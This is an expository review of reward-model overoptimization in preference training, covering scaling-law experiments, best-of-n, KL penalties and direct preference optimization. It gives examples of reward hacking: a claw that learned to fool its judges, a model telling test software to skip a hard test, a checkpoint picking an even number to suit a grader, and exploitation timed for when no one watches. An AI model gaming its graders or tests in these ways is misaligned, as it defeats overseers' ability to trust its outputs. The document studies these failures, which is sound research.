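# Reward-model overoptimization as an alignment failure that needs no strategic capability

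## Reward models, optimization pressure and strategic capability

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model on human preferences. They score its answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and train the language model to give answers that score well. The answers improve at first, but after a certain point the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

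The practice grew out of the limits of ordinary training. A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Developers then usually train it further on sample answers that people wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains why few developers stop there. Good sample answers are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer that somebody could write out. It is much easier to pick the better of two answers.

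Preference training refers to methods that use such judgments to train a model. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting the judgments, fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used RLHF for their chat models. Researchers call the language model in RLHF the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt.

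### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers often build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. They train it on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset, in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

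The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns choices like this one into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer a 2 and the Zuma answer a 1. With a difference of 1, the formula predicts that people will pick the Ramaphosa answer about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and no difference gives 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which in this case means moving the two scores further apart. A score of 2 means nothing on its own, because comparisons can only determine the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%.

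Preference labels also don't record the reason for the choice. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a reward model could predict the person's choice from any of those features. If longer answers mostly win in the training data, a reward model that rewards length will predict the data well. It may then keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any the annotators saw.

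A second gap would remain even if the reward model predicted human choices perfectly, because people sometimes choose badly. Casper and colleagues point out that the training signal is human approval, which can differ from quality. They cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

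The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training of the policy. A developer draws n responses to the same prompt, scores each one with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Raising n increases the optimization pressure, or how strongly the procedure selects for a high score.

Researchers measure how far such a procedure has moved the responses with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimized policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is

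KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. At 2 nats, the optimized policy typically gives its own responses about seven times the probability that the starting policy gave them (e² ≈ 7.4). For best-of-n nobody has to estimate anything, because a formula supplies the value:

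KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 4 responses gives a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.6 nats. The best of 16 gives 1.8, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 responses per prompt. This kind of search stays close to the original policy in that it only returns responses the policy produced unaided.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Then the cycle repeats with the altered policy, so the changes build on each other. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy trained on score alone can drift far from where it began and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance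 and maximize

average score − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where τ sets how much each nat costs. With τ at 0.1, a change that moves the policy 5 nats away has to raise the average score by more than 0.5 to be worth making. The penalty limits how far the policy goes, but it does nothing to correct the reward model.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning under a KL constraint. Preference training also includes methods, such as direct preference optimization, that train the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

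KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization because it also increases when a policy changes in ways unrelated to the score. It is useful for comparing amounts of optimization by the same method, but poor for comparing different methods.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

Detecting overoptimization requires two scores. The proxy score comes from the reward model being optimized against. The gold score serves as the truth in the experiment, and may come from a panel of human judges or, where human judgments would cost too much, from a fixed, larger reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a larger reward model and found that the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy score past the point where the gold score starts to fall.

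Gao and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The most quoted version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert credits that wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

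Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets a higher proxy score on new prompts as well as old ones, but that score no longer tracks what users want. Testing on held-out prompts will therefore not reveal the problem if the same reward model grades the test.

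### Three things called reward hacking

Much of the literature calls all this "reward hacking", but the term is too broad. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to everything from padding answers with extra words to rewriting the tests that grade a program. That range includes at least three different processes, which require very different capabilities from the policy.

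One form of overoptimization is a search that finds the reward model's mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) plots the accuracy of best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rises and then falls as the number of samples grows, which the paper calls reward hacking. The policy does not change during the search and never receives a score. If one response in a thousand contains something the reward model overrates, a search over a few thousand responses will probably find it, and the policy does not have to aim at anything for this to happen.

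Another is a learned habit, where training has changed the policy so that it more often produces responses that exploit an error in the reward, because those responses scored well. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, recount a 2017 experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, where it looked to the human judges as if it were grasping the ball. The policy needed no concept of a judge, because training made the movements that judges approved of more common. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, make the same point about current language models. They write that a model may always insert a line telling the testing software to skip a difficult test, without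 ever reasoning about how anyone rewards it.

The remaining process is knowing exploitation, in which the policy has some idea of how its outputs will be graded and chooses them accordingly. Ngo and colleagues call this situationally-aware reward hacking. They worry that such a policy could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Højmark and colleagues give a small example from a late training checkpoint of an OpenAI model. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

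*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to formally define reward hacking, as optimization of an imperfect proxy that leads to poor performance on the true reward. The definition fits all three cases and does not refer to what the policy knows or intends.

Strategic capability here means the ability to model one's own training or evaluation and to choose outputs for their effect on it. Knowingly exploiting a reward model's errors requires this ability, but finding them through search or exploiting them out of learned habit does not.

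Situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is an AI system in training, testing or deployment, meets only the first half of the definition. Ngo and colleagues found that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own architecture and training, but this doesn't show whether that knowledge affected anything else the model did. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines something closer to the full ability. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. This reasoning need not be correct, because a model can work out that somebody is testing it and still guess wrong about which answer earns the reward. It also need not determine what the model does, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it.

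It is often impossible to tell from an output alone whether a model is knowingly exploiting its reward or following a fixed habit. Ngo and colleagues list matching a supervisor's stated views among the tricks open to a situationally aware policy, but a policy with no notion of supervisors would learn the same flattery if agreeable answers had scored well. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes. They train two copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then check whether behavior follows the claim. A fixed habit should barely change. Experiments on older and weaker models avoid most of the difficulty, because those models were hardly capable of knowing exploitation. Old results are therefore useful here, even though they are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

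The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* divides the term differently, separating exploitation of a faulty training reward from "task gaming", which is cheating on a task set out in the prompt, for instance by writing code that passes the given tests and does nothing else. The two often occur together, but a model can learn to cheat from documents about cheating, without a faulty reward, and a faulty reward can produce flattery, which breaks no rule of any task. So a model's cheating on a coding test is not automatically evidence about reward models.

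### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can fail under optimization pressure. In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest measured value also selects for measurement error, so the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual cases where the ordinary relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, as a teacher does by changing the grades. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the fact that somebody is selecting on the measure.

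Manheim and Garrabrant note that regressional and extremal effects require only selection pressure. The reward model that overrates length is an extremal case once optimization has pushed answers beyond the lengths in its training data. Knowingly exploiting a reward model falls under adversarial Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues say explicitly that their models were too weak to do this. Learned habits are harder to classify, because a trained policy does look a little like an agent responding to an incentive. But if the training algorithm does all the selecting and the policy does not represent the measure, it seems more natural to class the result with the extremal cases.

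Overoptimization does not seem to require a model to be situationally aware, agentic (able to pursue goals over many steps) or superhuman. Some researchers expect preference training to fail only once models have one of these properties. Overoptimization may be evidence against their view, or it may be a different and milder failure than the one they have in mind.

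## The 2022 scaling-law experiment

Developers had noticed before 2022 that a language model can get worse when they optimize it too hard against a reward model, but nobody had carefully measured how soon the decline starts or how steep it is. Gao and colleagues, all at OpenAI, measured both in October 2022, and most later work on overoptimization builds on their curves.

### A reward model in place of human judges

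The main obstacle was the cost of human judgments. The differences between policies are often small, so it takes many comparisons to establish how often people prefer one to the other, and fitting a curve requires that many comparisons at every point along it. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had already built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They used this reward model's score as the gold score.

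The policy first generated pairs of responses to the same prompts. The team labeled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, which gave 100,000 comparisons. They held back 10% of these for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They dropped two even smaller models that did hardly better than chance. The team then optimized the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score throughout.

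The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, or 6 billion in the test of policy size. It had already learned from human-written demonstrations how to follow instructions. The team set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one, so a gain of 0.5 in gold score is half a standard deviation.

The gold model is larger than any of the proxies because human preferences are presumably too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and a small model learning from a big one is in a similar position, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They rebuilt the experiment with openly available models. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. Using human judges would have been infeasible,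 because they would have had to grade 12.5 million responses.

Drawing fresh samples for every value of n would take far more compute, so Gao and colleagues drew one large batch of responses per prompt and used it to calculate the average result of best-of-n for every smaller n. Suppose the batch holds three responses and n is 2. Best-of-n selects the response with the higher proxy score from each of the three possible pairs, so it selects the highest-scoring response twice and the middle one once. The expected gold score is therefore two-thirds of the first response's gold score plus one-third of the middle one's.

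### The two laws

The laws use d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural choice if scores follow a bell curve. The best of n draws then lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, so the selected score should rise roughly in proportion to d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), whose own law adds the amount of preference data, proves that in an idealized model of this kind the gain is at most √(2 KL) standard deviations.

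The proxy scores in the experiment did end up growing roughly in line with d. The gold scores did not, but Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe their rise and fall. For best-of-n,

R = d(a − b d)

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(a − b log d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the starting policy. The constants a and b are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n law, a is the gold score gained per unit of distance at the start, and b sets how quickly that rate declines. In the reinforcement learning law, a is the gain at a distance of 1 nat, because log 1 is zero. The logarithm makes the decline much more gradual than in the best-of-n law.

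Gao and colleagues relate the constants to the kinds of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. Random error in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, and they interpret a as reflecting this effect. Under standard assumptions about the error, though, it would never make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and therefore most of b, to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as responses move beyond the reward model's training data.

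The paper's first author posted a summary of it on a discussion forum under the username leogao. One commenter there saw no reason why Goodhart effects should separate cleanly into two terms. According to the reply, some regressional error does separate cleanly, but the rest is "a bit blurry". It seems safer to treat a and b as a good description of the curve than as measurements of two distinct causes.

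### Where the gold score peaks

The best-of-n law is a parabola in d, since R = ad − bd². Its slope is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at

d = a/2b

At that point the gain is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance at the peak and four times the KL divergence.

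For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gain there is b exp(a/b − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). That is e, or about 2.7, times the distance of the peak and about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

As an invented example, let a = 0.6 and b = 0.12 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 0.75 when d = 0.6/0.24 = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives an n of about 1,400 samples. Most of the gain comes much earlier, with 0.40 at 4 samples and 0.71 at 100. After the peak, the gain falls slowly. It is still 0.70 at 60,000 samples and would reach zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With these constants, a developer who took too many samples would waste a lot of computing power but lose little quality.

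The formula used to convert n samples to nats, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had long taken it to be exact. The bound is close to the true value when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. Their counterexample is a model that can give only two answers, each half the time. Its divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Short answers repeat more often than long ones, so the true distances in very large searches may be somewhat smaller than the published ones. That would shift points along the horizontal axis, but the gold score would still fall as n grew.

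### How well the laws held up

The team chose the best-of-n formula after looking at searches of up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats. They then ran searches of up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This test matters because a formula with two adjustable constants can fit many sets of data.

The reinforcement learning law has weaker support. The team acknowledges in the published version of the paper that they chose the law's form after seeing all the data. They could only fit the constants to the early part of each run and check them against the rest. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, so it presumably fails close to the starting policy. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix this, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

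Even so, the formula has worked elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Coste and colleagues also reproduced the general pattern. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, a family of open models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With reinforcement learning, overoptimization grew as training continued. With best-of-n, they had trouble seeing the gold score decline within 12,500 samples until they mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons, which is roughly how often human annotators disagree. When the reward model is trained on clean labels, best-of-n can evidently use many samples before the gold score falls.

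The laws describe averages over many prompts, and individual prompts are messier. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from a search with the 1.2B policy and a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| Samples (n) | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
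| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search finds the right answer, a sponge, at 10 samples and then discards it because the proxy gives a higher score to a sentence about stirring liquid. The proxy score cannot fall from one row to the next, because a larger search can always keep the old winner. The gold score goes up and down. It is also higher for the pothole than for the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too.

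KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty. Reinforcement learning therefore needs far more KL both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from earlier in 2022, reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

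Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score rather than against KL. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores, but its gold score peaks higher.

### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. With the policy and the data fixed, both constants of the best-of-n law changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every proxy, and only b changed, falling as proxy size increased.

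A small drop in b can move the gold score's peak a long way, because b appears in an exponent. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, again invented values, the gold score peaks at about 20 nats. If a larger reward model lowers b to 0.35, the peak moves to about 41 nats, and the gain there rises from 1.8 to 2.2. The developer can then optimize about twice as far before the gold score starts to fall.

More comparisons helped too, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.693. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, a reward model had a loss of 0.686, and four passes only lowered it to 0.684. Training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, and the gold scores after optimization were substantially better. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to pass the threshold,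 though the team warns that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this and that it may be a quirk of the setup.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of model size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. If they are right, a developer could use the loss to predict robustness before optimizing anything. But Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and found that optimizing against the one with the highest loss did not cause overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, so this is mostly evidence against using loss to choose between similar reward models.

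All these results are for a reward model that stays fixed during optimization. The paper also derives a formula for the case where the reward model is periodically retrained on fresh comparisons, but does not test it.

### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues found no sign that the usual KL penalty steers training toward real improvements and away from the reward model's errors. When they varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, but an unpenalized run stopped at that distance would have had the same gold score.

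At the same distance, penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones but no measurable improvement in gold score. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two scores, and the team switched it off in all their other experiments.

A commenter on leogao's post found this puzzling, since it means that the two kinds of training produce different policies that happen to get the same gold score. The only explanation in the reply was a guess that penalized runs take many more steps to travel the same distance, and that the extra steps may do "something weird". The team was also less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper, because it did not always hold under other training settings.

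Later work broadly agrees that penalizing a policy's distance from its starting point is an imprecise way to prevent overoptimization. Coste and colleagues could eliminate overoptimization with a KL penalty alone, but only by making it so strong that the policy performed significantly worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that a penalty kept the gold score rising consistently only close to the starting policy. The paper's explanation is that the penalty confines the policy to a region of a certain radius, while the region in which the reward model is reliable has a different shape. A limit tight enough to exclude the responses that the reward model scores inaccurately therefore also excludes good ones.

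### A larger policy did not overoptimize more

The policy matters more than the reward model's size or data for the question of whether overoptimization requires capability. If the failure depended on the policy's skill at finding errors in the reward model, a more capable policy should find them sooner. Its gold score should peak at a smaller distance from the initial policy, or its proxy score should exceed its gold score by a wider margin.

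Gao and colleagues tested this by optimizing two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Reinforcement learning against a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had moved less far from its starting point than the smaller one.

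The team had expected a larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster, and they offer one hypothesis for why it did not. Other researchers had shown that RLHF with a KL penalty resembles Bayesian inference, which revises initial beliefs in light of evidence. The starting policy corresponds to the initial beliefs and the reward to the evidence. On this view, a larger policy differs only in starting as a better imitation of the human demonstrations, and the same reward shifts it by about the same amount.

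This is the paper's most relevant result for the present question, but also one of its least well supported, because it rests on two policies, one only five times the size of the other. leogao calls it "very preliminary evidence". It counts against the idea that overoptimization grows steadily with the policy's ability, at least over this range. But both policies were weak by later standards, and similar results from the two cannot rule out a sharp change in more capable models.

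Later experiments also suggest that larger policies benefit less from training against a reward model. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained much larger policies against a fixed reward model with 32 billion parameters. The average gain on mathematics, programming and science questions shrank from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. They did not compare when the policies began to overoptimize.

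Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did track the decline, and policy size mattered in some of their runs. They trained policies to write stories, using 4-billion-parameter judges that picked the better of two stories, and took the gold ratings from a 32-billion-parameter judge. When the smaller judge reasoned in writing before choosing, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked near step 130 of about 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end. When the judge gave only its verdict, larger policies simply earned higher gold ratings.

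The two studies may not conflict, because Raychev and colleagues compare policies after the same number of steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compare them at the same distance. A policy that learns faster will reach its peak in fewer steps even if the peak lies at the same distance. Raychev and colleagues say that their data do not identify a mechanism. The 2022 result still does not establish that policy size makes no difference in general. A larger policy may well exploit a flawed judge sooner, and it could do so just by learning faster, without knowing that a judge exists.

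### Adversarial Goodhart and the case of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues do not expect their results to include adversarial Goodhart, because the models "are not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". If they are right, the whole rise and fall of the gold score occurred without any strategic capability.

The statement is a judgment about GPT-3 models, and no experiment in the paper tests it. The reinforcement learning case depends partly on that judgment, because training changes the policy's weights in response to the proxy score. This could in principle teach the policy something about what the reward model favors, and ruling out strategic use of that knowledge requires an argument about the policy model's limits.

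The argument is simpler for best-of-n, because the policy neither changes nor receives a score during the search. The 60,000th response comes from the same distribution as the first. The policy also could not have learned about the proxies beforehand, because the team trained them on comparisons between responses it had already written. One could store the 60,000 responses, delete the policy, and then run the selection with the same result. All the optimization happens in the choice among finished texts, and the gold score still declines once the search is large enough.

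Best-of-n could still involve strategy, since a capable model might guess that developers filter its responses and write with the filter in mind, even if its weights stayed fixed. But a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters is very unlikely to do this, and nothing in its training had rewarded such behavior. The best-of-n curves therefore come about as close as an experiment with language models can to isolating the effect of selection. When the team plotted gold scores against proxy scores, reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern, which is some reason to think that the same process was mostly responsible there too.

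### What the experiment leaves out

Besides the small number of policies, the main limitation is the narrow setting. All the reported experiments use InstructGPT's prompts and GPT-3 models, mostly with default PPO settings. The team mentions visually similar results with WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, and the reproduction by Coste and colleagues shows that the pattern does not depend on OpenAI's models. Neither result shows that the constants carry over, so these curves do not establish a safe number of nats for a different system.

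Using a synthetic judge also hides some of the overoptimization. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture and may share mistakes. If both overrate long answers, padding an answer raises both scores and counts as an improvement. The published version of the paper therefore says that the method can only give a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. This could make large reward models look somewhat safer than they are.

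RLHF can go wrong in three ways, according to leogao's post: the reward model may fail to capture its training data, it may fail on responses unlike that data, and the data may fail to reflect what people actually want. The third kind of error cannot occur in the experiment, because the gold score is correct by definition. In real preference training, it adds to everything the curves measure. leogao suggests that this error plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying a goal that matches human intentions.

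The experiment is also limited because it omits adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues thought it entirely plausible that AI systems would one day be able to manipulate their reward models. They warned that the scaling laws might then break down, perhaps abruptly and in a way that trends in weaker models would not reveal, and they advised caution in extrapolating from those trends.

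## Later controlled experiments and attempted remedies

The 2022 curves describe one setup, in which developers train a reward model once, freeze it, and optimize a GPT-3 policy against it. Researchers have since changed nearly every part of this setup. Some dropped the separate reward model, and others trained several at once or kept retraining one on new comparisons. At least one of these changes should have eliminated overoptimization if it were specific to the original setup.

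### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy straight from the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which relies on an exact solution to the penalized objective of RLHF, average score − τ × KL. For any reward r, the best policy takes the starting probability of each response, multiplies it by exp(r/τ), and rescales the results to add up to one. The same equation works in reverse. For any policy π, it gives the reward for which π would be optimal:

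r(y) = τ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which subtracts one response's score from another's. The constant cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt. DPO then adjusts the policy until the formula predicts people's choices well. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, and a response's score depends on how much more likely training has made it.

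The value of τ still determines how far the policy moves. To predict that people will choose response A over response B 73% of the time, the policy needs a score difference of 1. With τ at 0.5, this means multiplying the starting ratio of A's probability to B's by about 7 (e²). With τ at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 (e¹⁰).

During this training the policy generates no responses of its own, so it cannot produce one that a reward model overrates, which might prevent overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tried seven values of τ with each of three algorithms: DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which differ in how they penalize wrong predictions. They then used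 GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 other posts with human-written summaries.

With all three algorithms, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from its starting point and then fell. When τ was low, most runs did best after only about a quarter of one pass through the data, or roughly 23,000 comparisons, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. No policy had gone through the data twice by then, so memorizing repeated examples cannot explain the decline.

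The one exception was the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO, which showed little or no decline. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two scores, whereas DPO's loss always falls a little as the gap widens, and IPO policies drifted less. The smallest model did worst under every algorithm, moving furthest from its starting point and beginning to decline almost immediately.

The smallest model was not the safest, which suggests that overoptimization does not require capability. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of policy size as well as the 2022 test did, because a larger policy in a direct alignment algorithm is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were already known to be more robust.

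These runs also show the curve's rise and fall more clearly than its exact shape. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit them well, but so did a quadratic in d (the square root of KL), which is the form of the 2022 law for best-of-n. The two laws therefore cannot be distinguished using these data.

People tend to prefer somewhat longer summaries, and DPO exaggerates this preference. To test whether this caused the decline, Rafailov and colleagues retrained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length. The win rate still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the fall worse. Length was evidently only one of the features that training could exaggerate. It accounted for much more of the variation in the policy's implicit scores in the weakest model than in the larger ones.

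Their explanation is that the comparisons are consistent with too many different policies. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison in which A beat B and one in which B beat A. If all three responses start out equally likely, the DPO loss is minimized whenever A and B have equal probability. A policy could give them 50% each, or it could give them 0.5% each and the other 99% to C, which appears in neither comparison. Real prompts have an astronomical number of possible responses that, like C, were never compared.

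The team reproduced the effect in a toy problem, where a small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible paths. The network learned from three example paths and then from a single comparison between two of them. All three algorithms moved substantial probability onto paths outside the comparison, even though the network could not have had any concept of a judge or of training.

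A developer could easily miss the problem, because among models of the same size, neither a policy's training loss nor its accuracy at predicting people's choices was clearly related to its win rate.

Developers can also replace the numerical score with a language model judge's verdict, but Raychev and colleagues found in their story-writing experiment that this does not remove the problem either.

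### How far more comparisons can help

Gao and colleagues found that additional comparisons helped, but they found no neat law for how much. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Their theoretical model has a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability p. The policy can learn about the rewards only from M comparisons, and it may move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about them. They prove that its average gain is then at most

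σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms limits the policy's gain. One term, K, is the limit on distance, which gives the √(2K) ceiling behind the use of d in the 2022 laws. The other is a limit on information. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for the prompt. The policy has no data on other candidates, so it can do no better than the best of these, and its gain is limited by the √(2 log n) rule for the best of n draws, with n about 2pM.

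This second ceiling on the gain rises very slowly with more data. With p = 1, it is √(2 log 60,001) = 4.69 standard deviations for 30,000 comparisons and √(2 log 600,001) = 5.16 for 300,000, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 10%. Doubling it from 4.69 would take more than 10¹⁸ comparisons. Setting p = 1 is unrealistically generous because it makes every comparison relevant to every prompt. With p = 0.001, the same tenfold increase raises the ceiling by 25%, but from only 2.87.

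The experiments used far stronger models than the 2022 experiments did. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which the team paired into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the original policy.

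For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score over all values of n. For the 0.6B proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The pattern also held for the larger proxies and with enough label noise to reverse about a third of the labels. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the 0.6B proxies, so the experiments support slow growth of the peak with M more strongly than they support the square root in the formula.

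This work does not establish that quality falls. Aouad and colleagues analyze the height of each peak, which would be the same whether the gold score then dropped, leveled off or was still rising at the largest n. They also plot whole curves for four 0.6B proxies but do not quantify any decline.

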